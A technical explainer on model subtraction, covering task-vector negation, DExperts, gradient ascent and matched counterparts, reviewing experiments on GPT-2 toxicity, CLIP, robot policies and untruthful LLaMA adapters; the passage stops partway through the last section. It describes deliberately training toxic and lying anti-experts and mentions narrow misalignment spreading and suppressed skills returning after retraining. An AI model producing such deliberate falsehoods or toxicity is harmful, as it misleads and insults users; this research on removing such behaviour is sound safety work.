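# Subtracting a Misbehaving Model: What Is Removed Along With the Bad Behavior

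## What it means to subtract one model from another

Model subtraction is a family of methods that change a language model's behavior by moving the model away from a worse one. For instance, to make a chatbot less insulting, a developer trains a second model to be insulting, works out how it differs from an ordinary model, and shifts the chatbot in the opposite direction. Researchers have tried this on toxic language, false answers, memorized text and hazardous knowledge, and on individual motor skills in robots.

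The deliberately bad model is bad in only one respect. It still writes grammatical sentences, follows instructions and gets facts right. The abilities that the good and bad models both have are their *shared competence*, and pushing the good model away from the bad one can remove some of them. Any unintended loss of ability or knowledge is *collateral damage*.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

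A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns input into a prediction. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability the model assigns to the tokens that come next in the training text. Pretraining does this on a very large and varied body of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen collection, such as questions paired with good answers.

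Because a model is a long list of numbers, anyone can subtract one model from another of the same design, number by number. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave one such difference a name. A *task vector* is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model that the fine-tuning started from:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start

Adding τ back at full size turns the starting model into the fine-tuned one. *Negation* goes the other way:

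θ_new = θ − λτ

The number λ is the *subtraction strength*, which researchers usually choose by trying several values on held-out data. To remove toxicity, they take τ from an *anti-expert*, a model deliberately trained to show the unwanted behavior. An *expert* is a model trained on ordinary or desirable data.

Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to them. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, each weight matrix W becomes W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about 131,000. *LoRA* (2021), which proposed the method, reported that it can reduce the number of trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3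 by a factor of 10,000. A LoRA adapter is already a task vector because γBA contains the whole change from fine-tuning, so a developer can subtract it without comparing two full models.

### Subtracting scores, and training against examples

Subtraction can also happen while the model is writing. For every possible next token a model computes a raw score, or *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, ran three models side by side and drew each token from the combined scores

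z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z holds the main model's logits, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's. Here α is the subtraction strength. No weights change, but all three models have to run for every token.

The formula includes an expert because subtracting an anti-expert alone can make ungrammatical words more likely. Suppose the choice is among a polite word, an insult and a word that would break the grammar, and the main model gives them logits of 3, 2 and −4. The ungrammatical word then has a probability below 0.1 percent. An anti-expert gives the same words logits of 2, 4 and −4. Subtracting these with α = 1 leaves 1, −2 and 0. The insult becomes less likely, but the ungrammatical word's probability rises to about 26 percent. The anti-expert had learned grammar too, so it gave that word a negative logit, and subtracting a negative number raised the word's score. An expert with logits of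 3, 1 and −4 fixes this. It gives the ungrammatical word the same logit as the anti-expert does, so the difference between them leaves that word's score unchanged. The combined logits are 4, −1 and −4, and the ungrammatical word stays below 0.1 percent. Where no expert is available, Liu and colleagues use the main model instead, which gives (1 + α)z − αz⁻.

A developer can train a model against bad examples without an anti-expert. The developer collects a *forget set*, the examples the model should unlearn, and usually a *retain set*, the examples on which its behavior should stay the same. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these updates stay just as strong on examples the model has already forgotten. The paper proposes *negative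 preference optimization* (NPO), a bounded form of gradient ascent whose updates weaken as the model forgets an example.

Gradient ascent can also damage shared competence. A toxic comment consists mostly of ordinary words in an ordinary order, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of those words and the punctuation as well as the insults. Training on the retain set counteracts this, much as the expert does in the logit formula.

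### The shared part and the trait

The same problem has a compact form in weight space. Write the anti-expert's task vector as a sum:

τ = s + u

Here s is what any model would learn from data of that kind, such as the format, the subject matter and the habit of answering a question when asked one, and u is the unwanted trait. Negation then gives

θ − λτ = θ − λs − λu

The developer wanted to subtract λu and has subtracted λs as well. The remedy is a *matched counterpart*: a model trained on data like the anti-expert's but without the unwanted trait. In the ideal case its task vector is s and nothing else, and subtracting the difference between the two models cancels the shared part:

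θ − λ(τ − s) = θ − λu

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. The first coordinate is skill at following instructions, and the second is the tendency to insult. A pretrained model sits at (0, 1), with no skill at following instructions and a mild tendency to insult that it picked up from its training text. Ordinary instruction data moves it to (4, 1), and this is the good model that a developer wants to clean up. The anti-expert starts from the same pretrained model and trains on instructions with insulting answers, which moves it by τ = (4, 2), the sum of s = (4, 0) and u = (0, 2). The table shows the result when the developer chooses λ so that the tendency to insult falls to exactly zero.

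| What the developer subtracts | Vector | λ | Good model ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The anti-expert's task vector alone | (4, 2) | 0.5 | (2, 0) |
| Anti-expert minus an exact counterpart, (4, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.5 | (4, 0) |
| Anti-expert minus a counterpart with less training, (3, 0) | (1, 2) | 0.5 | (3.5, 0) |
| Anti-expert minus a counterpart trained to be courteous, (4, −2) | (0, 4) | 0.25 | (4, 0) |

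Plain negation removes half of the instruction-following. At λ = 1 it would remove all of it, and the model would land at (0, −1). An imperfectly matched counterpart leaves a remainder, here half a unit. A courteous counterpart has the opposite trait, so subtracting at half the strength removes the same amount of the trait. In general, removing an amount t of the trait by plain negation reduces instruction-following by t times the length of s divided by the length of u. This loss is small when the anti-expert learned little besides the trait.

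That ratio partly answers a natural objection. A task vector already leaves out whatever the fine-tuned model and its starting point have in common. Most of an anti-expert's grammar and world knowledge comes from pretraining, so it should mostly drop out of τ. Only what the fine-tuning added or sharpened remains in s. So s should be large when the anti-expert had to learn instruction-following from scratch, and small when it began as a finished chatbot.

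A harder objection is that the equation τ = s + u doesn't determine the shared part, s, because any vector can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways. A matched counterpart settles the choice by experiment, because s is then the change that a second training run produced. Other methods infer s from geometry. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an anti-expert combines a general capability with a deficiency, and looks for the general part in the direction midway between the expert and the anti-expert. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) treats a direction as shared when it recurs across a pool of task vectors, so the result depends on which other models are in the pool.

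Two recent designs show how closely a pair of models can be matched. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, study how narrow training on bad data spreads to unrelated prompts. For twelve of their thirteen bad datasets, they train a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. They use these pairs for measurement. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, use a pair for editing. They generate about 18,000 documents from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and a similar number from a handbook on careful work that has no values content, through nearly identical steps. They train an adapter on each corpus from the same initialization, then add the difference between the adapters instead of subtracting it, because they want to add a good trait.

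Their control adapter by itself made models easier to talk into harmful answers, so s, the shared part of a fine-tune, can affect safety as well as competence.

### Three sources of loss

An exact counterpart would solve the problem if the shared part were its only cause. But two other things can go wrong, and we can't tell from a drop in a test score which of the three caused it.

Subtraction can cause damage by removing **the shared component**, which is the λs term in the algebra above. If this is the cause, replacing the raw task vector with a matched difference shrinks the damage and reduces the trait by the same amount as before.

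A large enough change to a model's weights does harm, whatever its direction. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of models with seven to eight billion parameters in random directions. Scores on knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety tests barely changed until the shift reached a certain size, then collapsed, a pattern they call a basin. When they searched for the most harmful direction, a very small shift was enough to make scores collapse. Directions produced by fine-tuning fell somewhere in between.

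The usual way to test whether the damage comes from the task vector's size is to subtract a random vector of the same length, which Ilharco and colleagues include in their experiments. If the random vector does equal damage, length is the likely cause. If it does none, the task vector's damage may still not come from removing a specific skill, because Chen and colleagues' results imply that random directions are among the least damaging. A trained direction can do more harm than a random one of equal length without carrying any identifiable skill.

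A trait and an ability are entangled when the same weights serve both. Weights that help a model produce insults probably also help it recognize them, which a content moderator needs to do. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an ability depends on the first coordinate plus half of the second. The good model at (4, 1) scores 4.5. A perfectly clean subtraction of u moves it to (4, 0), where it scores 4. No choice of counterpart can recover that half unit, because the trait itself contributed it.

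Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, offer evidence that entanglement is common. They tested whether the directions in which safety training had changed a model's weights most were specific to safety. Updates along those directions increased both mathematical skill and harmfulness. When the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers and then removed those directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together. The result held across five models, the largest with seven billion parameters. This is evidence against methods that look for an existing safety region in the weights, but weaker evidence against matched differences, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not test and which do not assume such a region exists.

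### What "removed" can mean

If a model no longer insults anyone in testing after subtraction, the weaker claim is that the behavior is absent from its outputs. A much stronger claim is that the model now matches one that never trained on the offending data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the stronger claim, which requires the edited model to be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removal, which concerns the influence of data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which concerns outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level in between, where the information has faded from the model's internal representations but the model still doesn't match a retrained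 one.

Further training can reveal the difference between a model that had a skill erased and one that never learned it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes chess models in which a skill erased by gradient ascent came back within 12 training steps, while models that had never learned the skill barely changed under the same training.

Subtraction experiments can almost never support the stronger claim. No definite list of examples F defines a tendency such as rudeness, so nobody can say what the retrained model would be. Yoon and colleagues describe such goals as policy-defined, meaning that someone has to decide what the model should and should not do. Negation is also odd because the good model usually never trained on the anti-expert's data, and its rudeness came from pretraining. The fair comparison would be a model pretrained without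 rude text, which is expensive to build and hard even to specify.

### Measuring what went missing

The most common measure of collateral damage is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token in a text. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better. A model with a perplexity of 16 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

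Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Ilharco and colleagues measure how well the edited model predicts held-out Wikipedia text, which detects a general decline in language modeling. Because this measure averages over all tokens, it can miss losses that affect only a few. If an edit makes 1 percent of tokens a thousand times less likely, perplexity rises by only about 7 percent, yet those tokens may be the names or dates that made the sentences true. Liu and colleagues have a larger model score the text that the edited system writes. This detects garbled output, but a model stuck in a loop can still score well because its text is very predictable.

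Repetition scores cover that gap by detecting looping or a narrowed vocabulary. Hu and colleagues count repeated runs of four tokens, and Liu and colleagues count the distinct words and short phrases across several continuations of a prompt. Neither score measures whether varied, fluent text is true or answers the question.

Testing knowledge and reasoning requires questions with right answers, commonly those in MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school-level math word problems). These tests detect lost facts and broken chains of calculation, but a model can keep its multiple-choice score and still get worse at writing a paragraph. A steady score can also mean only that the model remains inside its basin. Chen and colleagues found that probability-based measures change smoothly over the same range in which answer-based scores stay flat, so perplexity may reveal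 drift that these tests miss. A model can also fail a test with its knowledge intact because it has started to refuse or to ignore the answer format.

Some measures of success also improve when the model breaks. For example, a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish no longer insults people. Domingues and colleagues therefore score coherence and refusal separately from misbehavior. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) rate response quality separately from forgetting, and found that some models with high forgetting scores had collapsed.

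A *control task* is a test that researchers use to look for collateral damage in abilities unrelated to the unwanted behavior. For an image classifier that should forget street signs, it might be recognizing everyday objects. Researchers can detect damage only in the abilities they test, and abilities closely related to the deleted behavior are more likely to be damaged than distant ones. An average over many control tasks can also hide severe damage to one of them. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) subtracts single skills from robot-control models and reports edits that kept most of the average performance on the other skills but reduced performance on one of them to zero.

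## Negating a task vector in GPT-2, image classifiers and robot policies

The simplest form of model subtraction uses one anti-expert and no matched counterpart. When Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation in 2022, they tested it on GPT-2, a family of text generators from OpenAI, and on CLIP, a family of image models. Negation sharply reduced the target behavior in both and barely changed performance on the control task. Later tests with more control tasks showed much larger losses.

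### GPT-2 and toxic comments

To make the anti-expert, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. They used only comments that scored above 0.8. They subtracted the resulting task vector from the original GPT-2 Large and generated 1,000 texts, each beginning with "I don't care if this is controversial". The Detoxify classifier rated the texts for toxicity. The control task was predicting Wikipedia articles.

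| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Anti-expert | 57% | 16.6 |
| After negation | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| After subtracting a random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

Negation cut toxic outputs by a factor of six and raised perplexity by half a point. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures. Gradient ascent removed all toxic outputs by destroying the model, raising its perplexity above ten billion. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only about 50,000.

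The half-point increase in perplexity partly reflects a limit the researchers set. They tried subtraction strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. So the experiment measures how much toxicity negation can remove within that limit.

The effect was weaker in smaller models. Toxic outputs fell from 4.3 to 1.8 percent in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent in GPT-2 Small. The drop in GPT-2 Small, from 37 toxic texts in 1,000 to 25, could be due to chance, and a random vector gave 32.

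The anti-expert predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as the original model did, so fine-tuning had changed little that this control could detect. Besides toxicity, the anti-expert probably learned the short, informal, argumentative style of online comments. Wikipedia articles are a poor test for the loss of that style, and Ilharco and colleagues report no test of whether the edited model got worse at writing polite comments. GPT-2 also had fewer abilities to lose than OPT and Llama-2, larger models in which other researchers later negated toxicity.

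### Making an image model forget a task

CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify images by comparing them with category names. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks: car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and two sets of satellite images. Their control task was ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 mostly everyday categories. They negated each task vector in turn, using the largest strength, up to 1, that kept at least 95 percent of the original ImageNet accuracy.

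The table gives accuracy in percent for three versions of CLIP, of which ViT-L/14 is the largest. "Target" is the average accuracy over the eight tasks.

| | ViT-B/32 target | ViT-B/32 ImageNet | ViT-B/16 target | ViT-B/16 ImageNet | ViT-L/14 target | ViT-L/14 ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.3 | 63.4 | 55.2 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Negation | 24.0 | 60.9 | 21.3 | 65.4 | 19.0 | 72.9 |
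| Random vector | 45.7 | 61.5 | 53.1 | 66.0 | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 90.2 | 48.2 | 92.5 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 72.6 |

Results on individual tasks varied widely around the averages. On ViT-L/14, negation lowered accuracy from 68.3 to 50.8 percent on scenes, but from 76.4 to 2.7 percent on handwritten digits. A model that had simply forgotten the digits and always gave the same answer would score about 10 percent, because the ten digits are about equally common in the test. To score as low as 2.7 percent, a model must still tell the digits apart well enough to avoid the right answer. Negation seems to have disrupted the link between the digits and their names while leaving much of the ability to recognize them intact.

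Negation worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had raised accuracy most. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that a small gain gives a less clear direction to reverse. They call this a limitation because negation then works poorly on behavior a model already shows strongly, which may be the behavior a developer most wants to remove.

The table isn't quite fair to gradient ascent, which does very badly in it, because the researchers scaled the task vector to preserve ImageNet accuracy but applied the full change from gradient ascent. When they moved the original model only part of the way toward the gradient-ascent model, they got a better trade-off between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than negation gave.

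ImageNet, the control task, is also unlike most of these tasks. The task vectors for handwritten digits and house numbers are more similar in direction than most pairs, and earlier work found that adding the handwritten-digit vector sometimes improves accuracy on house numbers. Subtracting that vector may therefore make a model worse at reading house numbers, and ImageNet accuracy would not measure that loss.

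### What the random vector can tell us

Ilharco and colleagues made the random vector by drawing random numbers for each layer and scaling them to the length of the task vector in that layer. On ViT-L/14, negation and the random vector both lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. The loss may therefore come from the size of the change, with negation removing nothing the model uses for ImageNet. The results for the other two models fit this explanation less well. The random vector lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on ViT-B/32, compared with 2.5 for negation, and by 2.3 points on ViT-B/16, compared with 2.9. Size would account for about three quarters of the loss on these two models.

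The rule for choosing the strength weakens this argument. The paper describes using the random vectors in the same way as the task vectors, which presumably includes raising the strength until ImageNet accuracy neared the 95 percent floor. Any two methods pushed toward the same floor will show similar losses, whatever the cause. The ViT-B/32 results fit this pattern, since ImageNet accuracy averaged 60.9 percent with both negation and the random vector on six of the eight tasks. The two methods differed only on the other two tasks, where the random vector did not change ImageNet accuracy. To separate size from content, the researchers would have to compare ImageNet accuracy at equal strength.

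The random-vector control shows that direction matters for the target task. For the same loss of ImageNet accuracy on ViT-L/14, negating the task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points, and the random vector lowered it by 3.9. Across the whole range of strengths, random vectors lowered target and ImageNet accuracy together, while task vectors lowered target accuracy first.

The control loss seems to have a different explanation in GPT-2. The random vector left GPT-2 Large at a perplexity of 16.4, while negation raised it to 16.9. If the same rule set the strength of both vectors, the random one must have been at full strength, because it never came near the limit. It was then at least as long as the vector that negation subtracted but did no measurable harm, so the half-point increase came from the task vector's direction. GPT-2 Medium shows the same pattern, with 18.5 for the random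 vector and 18.9 for negation, but in GPT-2 Small both gave 25.3. These results still don't show that the model lost a particular skill, because random directions are among the least damaging.

If negating the vector lowers ImageNet accuracy by removing a shared ability, adding it should strengthen that ability and raise accuracy, at least for small changes. Fine-tuning is the same as adding the vector at full strength, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy in all three CLIP models, by as much as 15 points in ViT-B/32. Because accuracy fell in both directions, distance from the original weights probably did much of the harm, though the vector was not added and subtracted at the same strength.

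### When theory predicts clean negation

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named the property that makes negation work. Under *weight disentanglement*, a model's output splits into separate parts, one for each task, and each task vector affects only its own part, on its own task's inputs. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x. Perfectly clean negation would then mean

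f(x; θ₀ − λτ) = f(x; θ₀)

for every input x outside the target task. The researchers found that CLIP comes close to this only in a small region around its pretrained weights, θ₀.

A linear approximation shows why distance matters. Near θ₀,

f(x; θ₀ − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) − λ τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f lists how much the output changes with each weight. If τ·∇f is zero for every control input, subtraction at any strength leaves the approximation unchanged. A real network also has terms that grow with λ² and higher powers, so even a clean direction can do harm at a large enough strength. The researchers tested models that follow the linear formula exactly and found them more disentangled than ordinary ones. But these models were less accurate on individual tasks, and they remained worse overall after editing.

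*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that disentanglement describes a good outcome without explaining it. The paper proves that one internal property of a model is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Developers cannot easily train for that property, so the proposed method trains for orthogonality instead.

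Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, asked how the relation between two tasks affects negation. They analyzed a transformer, the network design behind most language models, with a single layer. Each task is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on whether a certain pattern μ or its opposite −μ appears more often in the input. The product ρ = μ₁·μ₂ measures how the two tasks relate. It is zero for unrelated tasks, positive for aligned tasks and negative for contradictory ones. The edited model is

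θ₀ + τ₁ − λτ₂

and the goal is to keep the first task and fail the second. In the paper's theorem:

- For unrelated tasks, subtraction at any strength works, but the bound on the first task's error grows in proportion to λ.
- For contradictory tasks, subtraction works up to a limit of the order of 1/ρ².
- For aligned tasks, the theorem guarantees nothing for subtraction. It covers only models to which a developer adds little or none of τ₂, and only when the tasks are not too closely aligned.

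The guarantee for unrelated tasks holds even when nothing is subtracted (λ = 0), because the model in the theorem never learned the second task. The theorem therefore proves that subtraction does limited harm to the first task, but not that it can remove an ability the model already has.

Li and colleagues checked the three cases with an image model that classified colored digits as odd or even. In the task to keep, 95 percent of odd digits were red and 95 percent of even digits were green, so color was a useful hint. In the task to forget, color was uninformative, gave mostly the same hint, or gave the opposite one. They chose the subtraction strength that produced the largest gap in accuracy between the two tasks.

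| Relation | Measured correlation | Best λ | Accuracy on task to keep | Accuracy on task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.16 | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

With unrelated tasks, accuracy on the task to forget fell to chance, about 50 percent. With aligned tasks, subtracting nothing worked best. With contradictory tasks, the model was wrong on the task to forget 95 percent of the time, because it consistently applied the color rule it had kept, which gives the wrong answer on that data. The very low score on handwritten digits in CLIP also came from consistently applying a wrong rule.

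Their language test has the same structure. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. Then they subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book alone and measured how closely the model's output matched each book. At λ = 1, the match fell by 37 percent for the first Harry Potter book, but also by 35 percent for the second and 15 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*. With a LoRA adapter, the drops were 36, 24 and 14 percent.

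Removing a tendency to insult probably resembles the aligned case more than the unrelated one, because insulting and polite answers rely on much the same abilities.

### Raising the subtraction strength

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, tested a range of strengths up to λ = 4 on CLIP-type image models. Such a sweep should show where the harm that theory predicts at large strengths begins. Their method reverses the effect of fine-tuning without directly subtracting its weight changes. They first record how fine-tuning on a task changes how closely a set of unlabeled images matches the task's category names. They then solve for a single matrix that reproduces those changes when applied to the model's representation of an image, reverse its sign and fold it into the model's last layer. The method can also transfer a task between models with different designs.

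The table covers eight tasks in four models, with each model as its own source. CIFAR-100, the second control, contains small photographs in 100 categories. The numbers are changes, in percentage points, from starting accuracies of 58.3 percent on the target, 77.0 on CIFAR-100 and 71.5 on ImageNet.

| λ | Target task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −24.8 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 1 | −36.3 | −2.7 | −4.2 |
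| 1.5 | −42.4 | −6.6 | −9.8 |
| 2 | −46.7 | −11.8 | −17.1 |
| 3 | −50.8 | −23.9 | −32.4 |
| 4 | −52.6 | −35.2 | −44.1 |

Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers target accuracy by another 11.5 points and accuracy on the controls, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by 2.3 and 3.1 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers target accuracy by 10.5 points and control accuracy by 9.1 and 12.8. Past λ = 1, target and control accuracy fall together, so the edit is no longer selective. From 2 to 4, target accuracy falls by 5.9 points, while control accuracy falls by 23.4 and 27.1. Park and Cho explain that their equation contains no term for what the model should keep. Once the target task is nearly gone, a stronger edit mostly damages the model's other abilities.

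The same tests include ordinary negation of weights, and whether it looks selective depends on the control task. At λ = 1, it lowered target accuracy by 30.1 points and ImageNet accuracy by only 1.6, but it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 13.4. Judged by CIFAR-100, negation had stopped being selective before λ = 1, because raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowered target accuracy by 8.1 points and CIFAR-100 accuracy by 9.3. Ilharco and colleagues used ImageNet as their only control for CLIP, so their experiments could have missed a loss like this.

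Adding and subtracting the vectors also both lower accuracy on CIFAR-100, this time at equal strength. Fine-tuning the same four models on the same eight tasks, which is equivalent to adding the vectors, lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 7.1 points on average, mostly because of the traffic-sign and house-number tasks. Subtracting these vectors lowers it more, so the removal of a shared ability cannot be the whole explanation.

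Park and Cho also tested an earlier method similar to the matched counterpart. Ilharco and colleagues had used differences between vectors to add abilities, such as rating Yelp reviews without labeled examples. They took a vector for rating Amazon reviews, added a vector trained on Yelp text and subtracted one trained on Amazon text. In the smallest model, accuracy rose from 88.6 to 89.9 percent. Park and Cho built similar combinations for photographs, sketches and paintings, and found that the subtracted vector, which was meant to cancel unwanted context, did not help. Leaving it out gave a better result in 63 of 96 cases. However, even ordinary fine-tuning gained less than three points on these tasks, so the experiment had little room to show a benefit.

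### Removing one skill from a robot

Robot control is a harder test because a small error early in a movement changes what the camera sees next, and errors accumulate. Wang and colleagues tested negation on vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Their main policy has about 1.4 billion parameters and performs ten skills in a simulator, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove.

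The researchers trained a separate model on each skill alone to serve as the anti-expert for that skill. All of these models started from the same weights. The researchers subtracted each model's task vector from the ten-skill policy, then ran each edited policy 20 times on every skill. They counted a skill as suppressed if it succeeded in at most 20 percent of runs, and called the edit selective if the other nine skills still succeeded in at least 40 percent of runs on average.

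At λ = 1, five of the ten edits were selective, with the target skill succeeding in 4 percent of runs on average and the other skills in 57 percent. Three edits did not fully remove the target skill. Putting a bowl on the stove and turning on the stove still succeeded in every run, and putting a bowl on the cabinet succeeded in 30 percent. The other two edits, which targeted putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack, reduced the success rate of every skill to zero.

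For each of the five selective edits, Wang and colleagues then chose the smallest strength at which the target skill never succeeded, preferring the highest average success on the other skills. They chose the strengths using 20 starting arrangements of the objects and tested them on 20 new ones. In the table, retention is a skill's success rate after the edit divided by its rate before, averaged over the other nine skills.

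| Skill removed | λ | Target successes | Average retention of other skills | Success rate of worst other skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
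| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

Suppression carried over to the new arrangements every time, but retention of the other skills averaged 52 percent and ranged from 78 percent to almost nothing. Before the edits, every skill had succeeded in at least 85 percent of runs. The researchers therefore call locality fragile, where locality means that an edit changes only its target.

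Some of the fragility comes from requiring complete suppression. At λ = 1, the cream-cheese skill still succeeded in 15 percent of runs, and the other skills kept about 64 percent of their performance. The requirement pushed λ up to 1.25, and retention fell to 4 percent. The two retention figures come from different starting arrangements, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. As in the image models, removing the last few points of the target skill did the most damage to other abilities.

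An initial test on four skills included a random vector of the same size, which allows a comparison that the CLIP results did not. The random vector lowered success on the top-drawer skill from 95 to 40 percent and on the wine-bottle skill from 100 to 85 percent. Subtracting the middle-drawer vector lowered these success rates to 0 and 15 percent. The size of the change could therefore account for more than half of the damage to the top-drawer skill, but little of the damage to the wine-bottle skill.

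Retention of the other skills was worst where the skills had most in common. In a second set of tasks, every skill involves picking up an object and placing it in a basket. Negation suppressed three of the four skills tested, but success on the other skills averaged only 5.8 percent. In a set of longer tasks with shared steps, negation suppressed two of four skills, and success on the others averaged 11.7 percent. These results fit the prediction that negation fails on aligned tasks.

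The angle between task vectors did not predict these losses. Its cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles, averaged between 0.013 and 0.014 in every set of tasks. For all ten skills in the main set, it averaged 0.011. If each vector is a sum τᵢ = s + uᵢ, where s is the same for every skill and the uᵢ are at right angles to s and to one another, then the cosine is |s|²/|τ|². This makes s only about a tenth as long as the whole vector, which is surprisingly short given that all ten models learned to move the same arm.

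Park and Cho's measurements may explain this. When they fine-tuned a model on the same task with different random seeds, the cosine between the weight changes was only 0.14 to 0.24, but the cosine between the effects of those changes on how images matched category names was 0.93 to 0.97. Two training runs can evidently store nearly the same ability in quite different weight changes. A cosine near zero between weight changes is therefore weak evidence that two skills are unrelated. This variation also makes a matched counterpart harder to build, because the counterpart has to store the shared part in the same weights as the anti-expert. Training both from the same initialization with the same random seed should help.

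Removing the geometric overlap between vectors did not make subtraction selective in the robot policies. Wang and colleagues tried to remove two skills at once, after first removing from their vectors whatever they shared with the skills to be kept. At full strength, success rates for both targets and the control skill fell to zero. At half strength, the control skill survived, but so did part of each target. Subtracting a simple sum of the vectors did no better. With two skills subtracted together at reduced strength, the remaining skills succeeded in 10 percent of runs, and with three or more, nothing worked.

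Training on a retain set, meaning examples of the skills to be kept, did not always preserve those skills better than negation did. Negating the middle-drawer skill lowered success on the other nine skills from 93.3 to 73.9 percent. Plain gradient ascent lowered it to zero. Two variants that also trained on a retain set left it at 66.1 and 88.3 percent, and retraining the policy without the drawer skill gave 95.6 percent. Negation used no data at the time of removal, but it required a separately trained model for the skill.

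These numbers come from a simulator and mostly from a single training run. When the researchers trained the middle-drawer model three times and subtracted each version at λ = 1, the skill succeeded in 0, 70 and 5 percent of attempts. But the general pattern recurred in OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter policy, where negation reduced the success rate of three skills to zero and left the others at about 51 percent on average.

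Wang and colleagues then retrained the edited policy on the middle-drawer skill. After 250 steps it succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while a model that had never learned the skill succeeded in none after the same training. They took this as a sign that negation had masked the skill without deleting it, though they tested only one skill with one seed.

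## Subtracting an untruthful adapter from LLaMA: extraction before subtraction

To produce convincing falsehoods, a model must interpret the question, stay on the subject and connect its sentences. Hu and colleagues expect subtracting the whole untruthful adapter to damage these abilities, so their method, *extraction before subtraction*, removes only the adapter's deficient part.

### The adapters

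Hu and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta that had not been through chatbot training. They trained one expert adapter on Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and another on WizardLM, a collection of more complex instructions.

The training data for the untruthful anti-experts came from ChatGPT, which was given the instructions used to train the experts and told to act as a "Lie generator" that changes facts slightly, so that the answer looks right but is wrong. Each untruthful anti-expert therefore has an expert trained on the same instructions with different answers. The toxic anti-expert has no matching expert, because its training data came from earlier work in which ChatGPT wrote instructions that toxic comments from Civil Comments could answer.

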